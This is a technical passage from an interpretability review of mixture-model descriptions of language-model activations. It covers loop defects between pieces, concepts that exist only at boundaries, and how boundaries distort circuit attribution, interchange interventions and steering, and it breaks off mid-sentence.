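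Systematic errors are a more serious concern, since more data doesn't remove them. Many of the regression maps nearly lose a direction. Converting such a map to an orthogonal matrix restores that direction to full length, so small errors can decide where it points. Keeping only links whose map preserves at least 1.5% of every direction's length reduced the largest connected group from 173 links to 90. Matching just two or three of the 32 directions at random, and the rest perfectly, would be enough to produce a mean shearing score of 0.20. On the loop score's scale, this is a mismatch of 0.285 per link, and four unrelated mismatches in a row would combine to about 0.57, close to the reported mean. As the filter on links became stricter, the mean loop score fell from 0.554 to 0.456, but only 17 of the 84 loops remained.

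The regression formula also does not subtract the average from the coordinates. On the circle, this would give the wrong sign at every boundary. Activations near a boundary have coordinates near +0.383 in one piece and −0.383 in the next, so the best line through the origin has a slope of −1, while the matrix from the bases gives +1. The shearing score would therefore be 1, its maximum, even though the curve is perfectly regular.

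The loop score also multiplies matrices that act in different coordinate systems, without converting between them. Q converts coordinates from the first piece to the second, and Pᵀ converts them back, so PᵀQ acts within the first piece, while the next factor acts within the second. Rotating the axes of an intermediate piece therefore generally changes the product, even though it doesn't change the activations. The score summarises how much mismatch builds up along a loop, but it is not the loop defect defined above. Multiplying the Q matrices alone would give the rotation part of that defect.

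Javidnia also verified numerically that, after choosing coordinates along a spanning tree, all disagreement sits on the remaining links. This follows from algebra for any set of orthogonal matrices, and the check succeeded just as well with random bases. One link has a shearing score of about 0.70 in the resampling experiment, but the highest score in the summary of all links is 0.374. Javidnia doesn't explain the discrepancy. A score of 0.70 is almost exactly what two unrelated rotations would give.

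### Directions that survive a loop and directions that don't

Going around a loop can leave some directions unchanged and rotate others. *Semantic Sections*, also by Javidnia, therefore tracks individual directions across the first paper's clusters. A section is a set of local directions, one in each of several connected pieces, that the transition maps carry approximately into each other. In this paper, the map around a loop is the product of the maps from each piece to the next, which avoids the mixing of coordinate systems.

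The search starts from 16 pieces with 32 directions each, or 512 starts per model. It carries each direction outwards for up to eight steps and averages the versions that reach a piece by different routes. It then removes pieces and links where the mismatch exceeds 0.25, or about 14°. Finally it sorts the results by their mean mismatch per link and by the mean defect around their loops:

- **Globalizable** sections cover at least six pieces, contain a loop, and have a mean loop defect of at most 0.35, or about 20°.
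- **Twisted** sections cover at least four pieces and contain a loop, but their mean loop defect is 0.35 or more.
- **Tree-local** sections cover at least four pieces and contain no loop.
- **Fragile** sections are all the others.

| Model and layer | Globalizable | Twisted | Tree-local | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 12 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Llama, layer 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
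| Qwen, layer 16 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma, layer 16 | 14 | 4 | 8 | 40 |

Most candidates are fragile, and only Gemma has more than a few that pass the loop test. Across 27 combinations of thresholds, Gemma's globalizable count ranged from 13 to 18 and its twisted count from 2 to 5. In layer 16 of Llama, the single globalizable section disappeared under some settings.

Tree-local sections provide little information about the network, because without a loop the maps have no way to disagree. Qwen's largest one covers 15 pieces with almost zero mismatch and accounts for 192 of the 512 starts. Six of its pieces appear to be among the 16 starting pieces, and with 32 perpendicular directions each, they would give 192 starts. The count of unique sections therefore seems to treat all the directions from these six pieces as one section. The merging rule would allow this, since it compares sections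 by the pieces they cover and their summary scores, but not by their directions.

The loop defects used to separate globalizable from twisted sections are also close to what accumulated error would produce. Llama's globalizable section has six pieces, one loop and a mean mismatch of 0.137 per link. If the loop passes through all six pieces and the errors point in unrelated directions, they combine to 0.137 × √6 ≈ 0.33, close to the reported loop defect of 0.320. Llama's twisted section has a mean mismatch of 0.123, which would give a defect of about 0.25 over a loop of four links, and the reported defect is 0.375. This excess is larger, but the section is one case selected from 512 starts, and the paper includes no run with random or shuffled maps to show how often such a case arises by chance. The defects also ignore signs, so a flip like the one on the Möbius band would count as perfect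 agreement.

The paper's main argument is that a section identifies a feature even when comparing raw directions fails. Gemma's 14 globalizable sections contain 1,221 pairs of local directions. Only 19.6% of these pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.3, and 2.6% above 0.5, so the directions in one section are far from parallel. But the paper counts two directions as the same feature because they belong to the same section, so its 100% recovery rate is true by definition. Labelled text from each piece would show whether the directions share a meaning.

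The second paper uses the clusters and maps of the first, so its results don't independently confirm the first paper's. Together, the papers show that maps between neighbouring clusters disagree along longer routes in three small models. They don't yet show how much of that disagreement comes from the network's geometry and how much from errors in the maps.

### A procedure with a baseline

An analyst can make that separation for a fitted mixture in seven steps:

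1. Link two pieces if enough activations fall in their overlap. For orthogonal maps between pieces of rank 10, 100 is a reasonable minimum, because the next step divides them in half. Report how many neighbouring pairs fall short.
2. Divide each overlap into random halves and fit a separate map to each half, including the shift. Leave out directions that the two pieces barely share, such as those with principal angles above 60°.
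3. List the short loops, starting with triangles, because errors build up along longer ones. Then add the shortest loops that triangles can't fill in, since these may go around a hole.
4. Compose the maps around each loop. Record the rotation, the shift and any sign reversal separately, and apply the composed map to real activations from the starting piece.
5. Measure sampling error by going from one piece to its neighbour with the map from the first half and returning with the inverse of the map from the second half. The true defect of this trip is zero. For a loop of three maps, multiply the typical result by √(3/2), because unrelated errors add in squares.
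6. Simulate activations on a flat surface with the same overlap sizes, spreads and noise, and run every step on them, including the clustering. This also reveals systematic errors, which the two halves share.
7. Shuffle the pairing of coordinates within each overlap and refit the maps. The result shows how large the defects become when the pieces have nothing in common.

The comparison with the simulation in step 6 is decisive. A defect is worth interpreting if it exceeds nearly all simulated defects for loops of the same length and recurs when the analyst refits the mixture with other seeds. If the analyst selected the loop from many, the comparison should use the largest defect in each simulation. Running the procedure first on a simulated circle and Möbius band will show whether it can detect a full turn and a flip.

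Restricting what may change helps to find the cause of a defect. *SEAM* (N'guessan and Kim, 2026) does this for regional scientific models, such as models of traffic or air quality, that are accurate separately but conflict where they overlap. Each possible cause permits only certain corrections, and the analyst rejects a cause if no permitted correction removes the conflict. For a mixture, one could first allow only changes of sign, then rotations of each piece's axes, and then new offsets. On a circle whose pieces point in random directions, changing signs makes all eight slopes positive, but no choice of offsets removes the 6.12. On a Möbius band, no choice of signs makes all the slopes positive.

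## Testing whether a concept exists only at a boundary

Besides distorting coordinates, a boundary can create a boundary-only concept, which the network itself doesn't have.

### How a boundary produces a concept

Suppose a network represents hue by an angle on a circle, from red at 0° through yellow, green and blue back to red. The activations fill the circle evenly, so the network has one continuous variable and no separate colours. A mixture model fitted to the activations can still suggest separate concepts in several ways.

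With eight pieces, the error is largest at the boundaries, where it reaches 0.051. A procedure that adds pieces where the error is largest would therefore put a ninth piece on a boundary, such as the one at 22.5°. If that piece covers the arc from 15° to 30°, its error is at most 0.006, and an annotator would probably call its examples orange. If the boundaries had been 20° further round, the ninth piece would have covered examples of amber instead.

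Two half-active pieces can also look like a feature. Under soft assignment with a noise variance of 0.0025, the mixed zone at each boundary is 8.5° wide and contains 2.4% of all activations. A method that searches the responsibilities for recurring patterns would find eight pairs of pieces, one for each boundary, each active together in its own narrow range of hues. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 widens each zone to 16° and nearly doubles how often the apparent feature occurs, without changing any activations.

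Blending two pieces can produce a point that matches no real activation. The midpoint between two centroids lies 0.10 inside the circle if they are neighbours and 0.31 inside if they are a quarter turn apart. If an analyst puts such a point into the network and names a concept after the output, the name describes the network's response to an activation it doesn't normally produce.

*The Shape of Beliefs* gives an example in which Llama-3.2-1B read long series of random numbers, and its predictions for the next number came to match the distribution each series was drawn from. The researchers then moved activations from series with a mean of 300 along the straight line towards those from series with a mean of 700. When the predictions reached a mean of 500, they were much more spread out than in either kind of series. Moving the activations along the curve of real activations instead kept the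 spread closer to its original value.

An analyst could mistake the wide prediction for a concept of uncertainty. The output alone doesn't rule out that interpretation, because the model also has real states with wide predictions. For example, when the mean of a series switched from 300 to 700 partway through, the predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

Finally, a boundary can cut a smooth variable in two, and the analyst may give each half its own name. Two hues 1° on either side of a boundary then get different names, although they are much closer together (0.035) than two hues at opposite ends of the same arc (0.765), which share a name.

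Accurate classification doesn't show that such a division is real. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, linear classifiers distinguished nine means between 300 and 700 with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, although the mean is a continuous variable. The series used only these nine evenly spaced values, which made them easier to separate. The classifiers' directions were more informative because they changed gradually from one mean to the next, and the researchers could estimate the direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400. Classifiers for unrelated categories, such as cats and horses, would not normally form a sequence like this.

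### When the boundary is real

The mixture may also have found a boundary that exists independently of it. The activations may form separate clusters, as the weekdays seem to, so that any good fit has to change pieces in the gap. Or the network may change its behaviour at that point, for example because a later neuron switches on, even though the activations fill the curve evenly. Either can happen without the other:

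| Fewer activations at the boundary | Abrupt change in output | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The boundary exists only in the description |
| Yes | No | The data form clusters, but the network has no switch there |
| No | Yes | The network has a switch along a continuous variable |
| Yes | Yes | The data form clusters that the network treats differently |

We should expect gaps between activations if each activation is a sum of a few features from a large set, because most points between two activations are not sums of this kind. In a toy example with eight features in three dimensions, where at most two features can be active at once, all activations lie on at most 28 planes and the rest of the space is empty. If a larger network has 100 features active at a time, the midpoint between two activations with no features in common would have 200 active features, each at half strength,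 and such activations should be rare.

This argument supports real boundaries between activations with different sets of active features, but not in the middle of a curved feature, where intermediate values are also allowed.

### The network's own linear regions

A network's weights define boundaries of their own. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed using these boundaries to explain what a network does. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU neuron in the first layer therefore divides the input space into an "on" side and an "off" side along a flat surface, and later layers add boundaries that can bend. Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the network computes a single affine function.

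Crossing a polytope boundary usually changes little, because neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of only one neuron. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* pointed out that a ReLU network with random weights also has polytopes. A boundary between two activations is therefore weak evidence that they differ in meaning.

Black and colleagues measured how densely the boundaries are packed in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They counted the neurons whose state differed between two images and divided this number by the distance between the images' activations. The density was slightly but significantly higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

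They also predicted that the network's classification would change where scaling an activation up or down crossed many polytope boundaries. This held only partly. Scaling activations up often changed the classification where there were few boundaries, so counting boundaries is an unreliable way to locate a change in behaviour.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) later measured the output directly in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took two prompts and replaced the activation after the first layer with points on the straight line between the prompts' activations. At each of 50 points, they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved. With prompts that called for different continuations, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then hardly changed again. With similar prompts, such as sentences ending in "a cloud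 of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly even rate.

Hundreds or thousands of neurons changed state while the output jumped once. Janiak and colleagues conclude that language models have stable regions much larger than polytopes. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and nearly absent in untrained models. In one model, interpolation after the seventh layer gave a smoother but still visible jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma, one of the two families that Shafran and colleagues describe with MFA.

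A straight line between the activations of unrelated prompts also passes through activations that the network doesn't normally produce. The jump could therefore partly reflect how the network handles unfamiliar activations, and it might not appear when one input changes gradually into another.

The last step of a language model has exact boundaries. The unembedding layer gives each token j in the vocabulary a score w_j · x + b_j, and the token with the highest score is the top prediction. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, show that the same token minimises

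‖x − w_j/2‖² − ν_j, where ν_j = b_j + ‖w_j‖²/4.

Expanding the square gives ‖x‖² minus the token's score, and ‖x‖² is the same for every token. The rule divides the space into one cell per token, and Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as a cell or a union of cells. By contrast, they regard the regions of a mixture as empirically defined clusters with no exact geometric structure.

However, an exact boundary isn't necessarily abrupt. Where two cells meet, their tokens are equally probable, and both probabilities change continuously across the boundary. In earlier layers, the network's regions also depend on the other tokens in the text, because attention brings in information from them.

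### Refitting with other seeds and piece counts

A concept that depends on a boundary should move when the boundary moves. To test this, the analyst keeps the concept's clearest examples, refits the mixture with different seeds and numbers of pieces, and checks whether the same examples still separate from their neighbours.

On the circle, a refit that rotates all eight boundaries at random has a 9% chance of putting one within 2° of a given boundary. Five independent refits would all do so about six times in a million. Real refits are less independent because they share the same data and noise model, so boundaries can recur on a smooth curve that is unevenly filled, even if it has no gap. A boundary that moves between refits is therefore stronger evidence against a gap than a boundary that stays is for one.

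The number of pieces also affects how broad the concepts are. Shafran and colleagues found that larger mixtures had a higher proportion of narrow pieces in Gemma-2-2B, while most pieces for Llama-3.1-8B remained broad even with 32,000. They suggest that extra pieces may mainly split broad concepts. If a piece about films splits into one for thrillers and one for comedies, this doesn't show that the network separates the two. The evidence that it does is stronger if fits with different numbers of pieces divide the same activations in the same place. When Shafran and colleagues compared starting centroids, they did not test whether concepts recurred.

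### Checking for a gap in the data

Next, the analyst checks whether activations become rarer at the boundary. The mixture's own density is unsuitable for this check because it dips between pieces even when the activations are evenly spread. On the evenly filled circle with noise variance 0.0025, the mixture's density at a boundary is about a third of its density in the middle of an arc.

Counts of real activations are better, but they can dip at the boundary even when the data are smooth. A simple method is to project the activations of both pieces onto the line between their centroids and count how many fall into each interval. On the circle, this produces a dip of about 8% at the boundary, because the curve runs parallel to the line there and at an angle to it elsewhere. The analyst should therefore compare any dip with the one the same method produces on smooth data.

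A missing dip doesn't prove there is only one cluster either. For two equally common, normally distributed clusters, the density halfway between them depends on how far apart their centres are. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, there is no dip. At three, the density halfway is 64% of the density at the centres, and at five it is 9%.

When an analyst can write prompts for each value of a variable, the spacing between the prompts' activations provides similar information. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured this spacing for numbers in six language models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average step elsewhere between 4 and 20. At 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

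Cacioli also compared two predictions for the distance between every pair of numbers. The first used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the second added a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of a boundary. The table shows how much the second prediction improved the rank correlation with the measured distances, averaged over the layers the study focused on. A negative value means the first prediction fitted better.

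| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Hot/cold boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.023 | +0.319 | −0.062 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | +0.032 | +0.305 | −0.069 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.060 | +0.268 | −0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | +0.063 | +0.279 | −0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.035 | +0.162 | −0.009 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.087 | +0.476 | −0.039 |

People use different words for the two halves of the temperature scale, but the activations showed no extra distance where people switch from "cold" to "hot". Cacioli attributes the effect at 10 and 100 to the change in written form. Token count can't be the whole cause, because both versions of Llama encode 9 and 10 as one token each and still show the effect at 10.

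The result at 100 is more convincing than the one at 10. At 150, where there is no boundary, the prediction with a boundary still gained between 0.012 and 0.042, which overlaps with the gains at 10. However, 15 is a closer control for the boundary at 10, and it gave negative values in all six models.

### Moving an activation across the boundary

A third test is whether the network's output changes abruptly at the boundary. The analyst moves an activation across it in small steps, puts each point into the network and records how much the output changes per step. The procedure needs three precautions:

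1. Use the points themselves and not the mixture's reconstructions of them, which jump at the boundary under hard assignment.
2. Follow the curve where possible, for example with activations from prompts that change the variable gradually. On the circle, the straight line between the middles of two neighbouring arcs passes 0.076 inside the curve.
3. Repeat the test with equally long paths that stay inside one piece. The output always changes somewhat, so only an unusually large change at the boundary counts.

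The position of the jump also matters, because in a mixture with thousands of pieces, a straight line between two unrelated activations may pass through several. If the output jumps only once, as Janiak and colleagues found, most of the boundaries the line crosses don't mark a change in behaviour.

Cacioli's study shows that a boundary can be clear in one layer's activations but affect the output much more in another layer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli fitted a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest and added it to activations while the model computed which of two numbers was larger. In layer 5, this changed the difference between the two answers' scores by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions. In layer 16, one of the middle layers, where the boundary is much clearer, the change was only 0.018, so the boundary there has little effect on this particular decision.

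The fitted direction separated the two groups perfectly, but this is not evidence for a boundary. It was fitted to 17 average activations, one for each number from 4 to 20. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a flat surface can almost always separate 17 points into any two groups.

### Measuring the false-positive rate

The three tests can all give positive results on data without real boundaries, so the analyst runs the whole procedure on simulated smooth data to measure how often this happens. A simple version draws points from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the network's activations. This distribution has one peak and no clusters, so every boundary in a mixture fitted to it is artificial. The proportion of these boundaries that pass the first two tests is the false-positive rate for those tests. A second simulation should add a smooth curve, because a single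 normal distribution has no curved features.

The crossing test also needs a network, since simulated points have no output. The analyst can use a smooth function to assign outputs to the simulated points, then count how often the procedure reports a jump. An untrained copy of the network is another possible control, similar to those used by Black and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues.

Suppose the procedure classifies 5% of the boundaries as real in the simulation and 8% in the network. If most boundaries in the network are artificial, about five of every eight that it classifies as real could be false positives. The simulation should also include some clusters with known gaps, because a procedure that rejects every boundary would produce no false positives but would miss every real boundary.

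Research on concept geometry has already produced false positives of this kind. One paper reported perpendicular directions and polytopes for concepts in language models. Golechha and colleagues (2025), cited by Ma and Wolfinger, later found that the same structures appear in high-dimensional spaces even for random sets of concepts with no meaning.

No one seems to have published a count of boundary-only concepts in a language model, or a false-positive rate for a mixture fitted to one. We therefore don't know whether boundary-only concepts make up a small or large share of the concepts that analysts report.

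### Why labels cannot settle the question

A piece with a convincing label can still be artificial. As Black and colleagues point out, a network computes an approximately smooth function, so any small enough region of its activation space should have a single meaning. On the circle, for example, any 15° arc contains similar hues wherever it starts, so an annotator can name it even if its edges don't correspond to anything in the network.

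Shafran and colleagues let annotators mark a loading as having no pattern, but neither the humans nor the language model did so often. This could mean that nearly all loadings have a pattern, or that annotators can find one in almost any set of related texts. The study has no control with randomly chosen directions to distinguish these explanations.

The human annotators often disagreed about whether a pattern was semantic or syntactic. On 58 loadings, their mean agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.29, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two labels were equally common, this would mean agreeing in about 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The language model agreed with the humans somewhat more than they agreed with each other (κ = 0.44). This supports using the model in place of a human annotator, but doesn't show that either is right. Deciding whether a whole piece is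 broad or narrow was much easier, and all annotators agreed on all 29 examples.

The interpretability fraction measures something else. It is the share of contributions, weighted by length, that made sense in context, which was 0.96 for MFA. Shafran and colleagues report only 0.29 for SAEs, but the two numbers come from different labelling procedures:

| | MFA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Parts to judge | One centroid and one local offset | Every active feature |
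| Judge | Graduate students for the local offset | A language model, compared with students on 100 labels (κ = 0.61) |
| Main question | Does the activation share a concept with its 10 nearest neighbours in the piece that is weaker or absent in the 10 farthest? | Does a published description of the feature fit the context? |

The SAE descriptions came from the texts in which each feature was most active, so they may not fit a text in which it is only weakly active. The MFA procedure instead uses the activation's own surroundings. On the circle, an activation would pass this test in any piece, even if all the boundaries moved by 20°, because its nearest neighbours share its hue and the farthest points in the piece have a different one.

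The weighting can also hide failures in the local offset. If the centroid accounts for 90% of the total length and has a sensible label, the fraction is at least 0.9 even when the offset makes no sense. The difference between 0.96 and 0.29 is therefore partly due to the procedures, and neither number measures how many boundaries are real.

A label test could provide some evidence if it included shifted boundaries. The analyst would collect texts from each original piece and from a shifted piece of the same size, centred on one of the original piece's boundaries. Annotators would label both without knowing which was which. If the shifted pieces received equally clear labels, the labels would not be evidence for the original boundaries.

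## Tracing circuits across boundaries

A circuit explains a behaviour as a chain of causes inside the network, such as a feature for line length that raises the probability of a line break. If the features come from a mixture, the nodes of the circuit are pieces and positions within pieces. When an activation crosses a boundary, one set of nodes replaces another, so the circuit diagram changes even if the network performs the same computation on both sides.

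Shafran and colleagues write each activation as a list of coefficients multiplied by a fixed dictionary. Each piece has one coefficient, R_k, for its centroid and ten coefficients, R_k ẑ_k, for its loadings. These coefficients can serve as circuit nodes, as SAE features can. But all eleven include the piece's responsibility, R_k, as a factor, so near a boundary they can change together regardless of how the local coordinates change.

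### Attribution at a tie

Attribution estimates how much each node contributes to an output, usually from derivatives. By the product rule, a small movement of the activation changes a loading's coefficient by

d(R_k z_k) = R_k dz_k + z_k dR_k.

The coordinate term, R_k dz_k, comes from movement inside the piece, and the assignment term, z_k dR_k, comes from the change in responsibility. When two pieces compete, dR_k equals R_k(1 − R_k) times the change in the log-odds, so a given change in the log-odds changes R_k most when the two responsibilities are equal.

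When an activation moves anticlockwise through a tie on the circle with noise variance 0.0025, its coordinate in the first piece is 0.383 and rising at 0.924 per radian, so the coordinate term is 0.5 × 0.924 ≈ +0.46. The log-odds fall at 29 per radian, so the responsibility falls at 29/4 ≈ 7.25 and the assignment term is 0.383 × (−7.25) ≈ −2.8. The coefficient therefore falls at 2.3 per radian. (These figures use distances along the line and leave out the pull towards the centroid.) Across the whole mixed zone, the coordinate rises from 0.31 to 0.45 while the coefficient falls from 0.28 to 0.05. Someone who reads the coefficient as the strength of a variable would report that the variable is fading.

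The error spreads to everything downstream. Suppose a later layer measures how far the activation has moved in the direction of the circle at the boundary. The correct rate is 1 per radian, and the nodes contribute as follows:

| Node | Contribution per radian |
|---|---|
| Centroid of the first piece | +2.704 |
| Local offset in the first piece | −2.137 |
| Centroid of the second piece | +2.704 |
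| Local offset in the second piece | −2.137 |
| Sum | +1.134 |

The sum is roughly right, but an analyst who ranks the nodes by size would find two that strongly contribute to a single smooth movement and two that strongly work against it. Adding each centroid to its offset removes most of the problem, leaving two contributions of 0.567. Near a boundary, the centroid and offset of a piece should therefore count as one node.

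In a language model, nearly all responsibilities may be close to 0 or 1. The assignment term would then be negligible for most activations and very large for a few, so an average over many inputs could depend on those few boundary points.

### Why hard assignment hides the jump

Under hard assignment, R_k is either 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it doesn't exist. The assignment term disappears, and the derivatives don't show that the description jumps.

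Adding up derivatives along a path can credit entirely the wrong nodes. Suppose an activation moves from the middle of one arc to the middle of the next. Its local coordinate is 0 at both ends, so the two descriptions differ only in their centroids, which lie 0.746 apart. But the sum of the derivatives credits 0.707 to the local offsets and nothing to the centroids. The remaining 0.039 is the jump at the boundary between the arcs. Comparing the descriptions before and after the movement reveals the change of piece.

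Soft assignment gives the correct total for every node only if the steps along the path are small enough. With a noise variance of 0.0025, measuring the derivatives at the midpoints of ten equal steps recovers almost all of the change in responsibility. With a variance of 0.0005, the mixed zone is 2.7° wide, and the same ten steps recover about 37% of the change. An analyst can detect this shortfall by checking whether the contributions add up to the difference between the start and the end of the path.

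Circuit analysis also divides an activation among the attention heads and other components that wrote it. Each component adds its own share to the local coordinates because they are linear in the activation, but responsibilities are not linear, so they can't be divided this way. Suppose two attention heads each move an activation by 3°, together taking it from 4° before a boundary to 2° past it. With only one head, it would stop 1° short. Under hard assignment, removing either head reverses the change of piece, so each appears responsible for the whole change.

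### Copying a position between pieces

Interventions provide stronger evidence than derivatives because they change the network's computation. In an interchange intervention, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it, the network runs on one input, the base, with chosen variables set to the values they would have on another input, the source. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) write this for an activation h as

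ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D) A h_base + D A h_source].

A is an invertible matrix that converts activations into new coordinates. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each coordinate to keep. The formula converts the base and the source with the same A, but each piece of a mixture has its own coordinate system, so the formula fails when the two lie in different pieces.

Put the middle of the first arc at 0° and the middle of the next at 45°. The base is at 15°, and the source is at 55°, which is 10° past the middle of its arc. Its local coordinate is sin 10° ≈ 0.174. Copying the angle should move the base to 55°, but the result depends on what the intervention copies:

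| Copied from the source | Resulting angle | Resulting radius |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate only | 10° | 0.99 |
| Coordinate converted to the first piece's axis | 40° | 1.27 |
| Piece identity only | 60° | 1.01 |
| Piece identity and coordinate | 55° | 0.99 |

Copying only the coordinate is the hardest mistake to notice because the result lies close to the circle and fits the first piece well. But it moves the base 5° backwards instead of 40° forwards. If the output doesn't change as expected, the analyst may conclude that the network doesn't use the variable.

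Converting the source to the first piece's axis gives a coordinate of sin 55° ≈ 0.819. Combined with the centroid's distance of 0.974, this coordinate puts the activation well outside the circle and 15° short of the source's angle. A transition map can't correct the error because it is accurate only near the boundary, and the source is 32.5° past it. Copying the piece identity and the coordinate together gives the right position, with a fitting error of 0.010.

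Under soft assignment, an intervention can also break the rule that responsibilities sum to 1. If it copies only the second piece's coefficients from the source into the base, both pieces have a responsibility of about 1, and their reconstructions add up to a point at radius 1.88. If it copies only the first piece's coefficients, both responsibilities are about 0, and the result is the centre of the ring. A method that learns which coefficients to copy should therefore copy all the responsibilities or none.

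Interventions can push activations outside their normal range even when no piecewise description is involved. Grant and colleagues prove this for a class of activations that fills a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of an activation at the disc's right edge with the vertical position of one at its top edge gives a point at distance √2 r from the centre, outside the disc. Their general proof covers every shape except boxes aligned with the axes. They also examined three common methods in real networks, including SAE reconstructions, and found that the altered activations differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from one another.

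Grant and colleagues call a divergence from the normal range harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs don't use or causes changes in behaviour that the test doesn't cover. On the circle, a radius of 1.27 would be harmless to a layer whose output depends only on the angle. But if a neuron switches on above a radius of 1.2, the intervention would activate a circuit that plays no part on ordinary inputs. The output could then match the analyst's hypothesis only because of that circuit.

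### Localization tests on language models

Shafran and colleagues used interchange interventions for their localization tests. The tasks on an entity's continent, country or language come from the RAVEL benchmark, and the multiple-choice task is called MCQA.

For these tests, they fitted a new mixture to each layer instead of using their large mixtures. They tried 25 or 50 pieces for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best settings. Because the procedure selects one piece per activation before it learns the mask, the mask can copy any of the combinations in the circle example except the conversion between axes.

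The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with that of four other methods. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which parts of an activation to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled examples to learn the matrix A in the formula above.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
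| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAE in every row and DBM in five of the eight. It was slightly better than DAS on continent but much worse on MCQA. These scores are close to those at each method's best layer, and the ranking differs at other layers. In layer 8 of Gemma, for example, MFA reached 56.0% on continent, compared with 66.7% for the SAE and 69.0% for DBM.

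In the first of the two control experiments mentioned earlier, using only centroids cut Gemma's MCQA accuracy from 80% to 39% but hardly changed its RAVEL accuracy. In the second, a single factor analyzer of the same rank matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only about 35% on MCQA. The RAVEL variables are therefore available from the piece identity alone or from one set of coordinates for all inputs, and dividing the activations into pieces brought no net gain in accuracy on RAVEL.

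It is less clear that MCQA requires a piecewise description. Shafran and colleagues argue for local models because the single factor analyzer failed. But PCA, which also uses one set of directions for all inputs, came within 2.3 points of the mixture in Gemma and outperformed it in Llama. The single factor analyzer may have failed because it had only 25 or 50 directions.

PCA also helps interpret a sudden change between layers. In Gemma, the mixture's accuracy on MCQA jumped from 36.1% in layer 16 to 80.3% in layer 17. PCA's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 77.9% between the same layers. Since PCA has no boundaries, the jump probably reflects a change in the network's representation.

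None of these tests separates boundary inputs from interior ones, and the published results don't include how often the base and the source were in different pieces. Low accuracy could come from failed interventions between pieces, a variable the description doesn't capture, or both. Splitting the existing scores by whether the two inputs are in the same piece, and then by the margin of each assignment, would distinguish these causes without new experiments on the network.

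### Steering towards a centroid

Steering changes activations to make the model's output express a concept. With a mixture, Shafran and colleagues move an activation part of the way to a piece's centroid:

(1 − α)x + αμ_k, where α is between 0 and 1.

SAE steering usually adds a multiple of a direction rather than interpolating. A comparison of the two methods for centroids used 100 pieces sampled from the 32K mixture in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. A language model rated the generated text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. Interpolation scored 0.24 on average and addition 0.124. The scores varied widely between pieces, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. For SAE features, addition scored 0.195 and interpolation 0.177, a small difference given how much the scores varied between features.

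The circle example suggests why interpolation works better with centroids than addition does. Interpolating from 0° towards the centroid at 45° with α = 0.5 moves the activation to 22° and leaves it 0.09 inside the circle, while adding half the centroid moves it only to 14° and leaves it 0.39 outside. A centroid is a position, so adding it to an activation, which already has a position, counts part of that position twice.

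However, interpolating over long distances can move an activation far from natural ones. Halfway to the centroid on the opposite side of the ring, the activation is almost at the centre. The steering scores can't show whether this happens in Gemma, because they use the best α for each piece and don't record which boundaries the activation crossed. In the main comparison, text steered with the 32K mixture in this layer was less fluent than text steered with SAE features (0.86 against 1.00). This could be because the activations were far from natural ones or because the steering was stronger.

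Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*) interpolated between the average activations for neighbouring values of a concept in Llama-3.1-8B, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and found that the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly. If a mixture puts a boundary between two such values, a smooth change in the output is a reason not to draw that boundary as a switch in the circuit.

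### A circuit that acts on a whole curve

The character-count circuit in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* shows what a piecewise account can miss. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, it has to compare several lengths, although its input contains only tokens:

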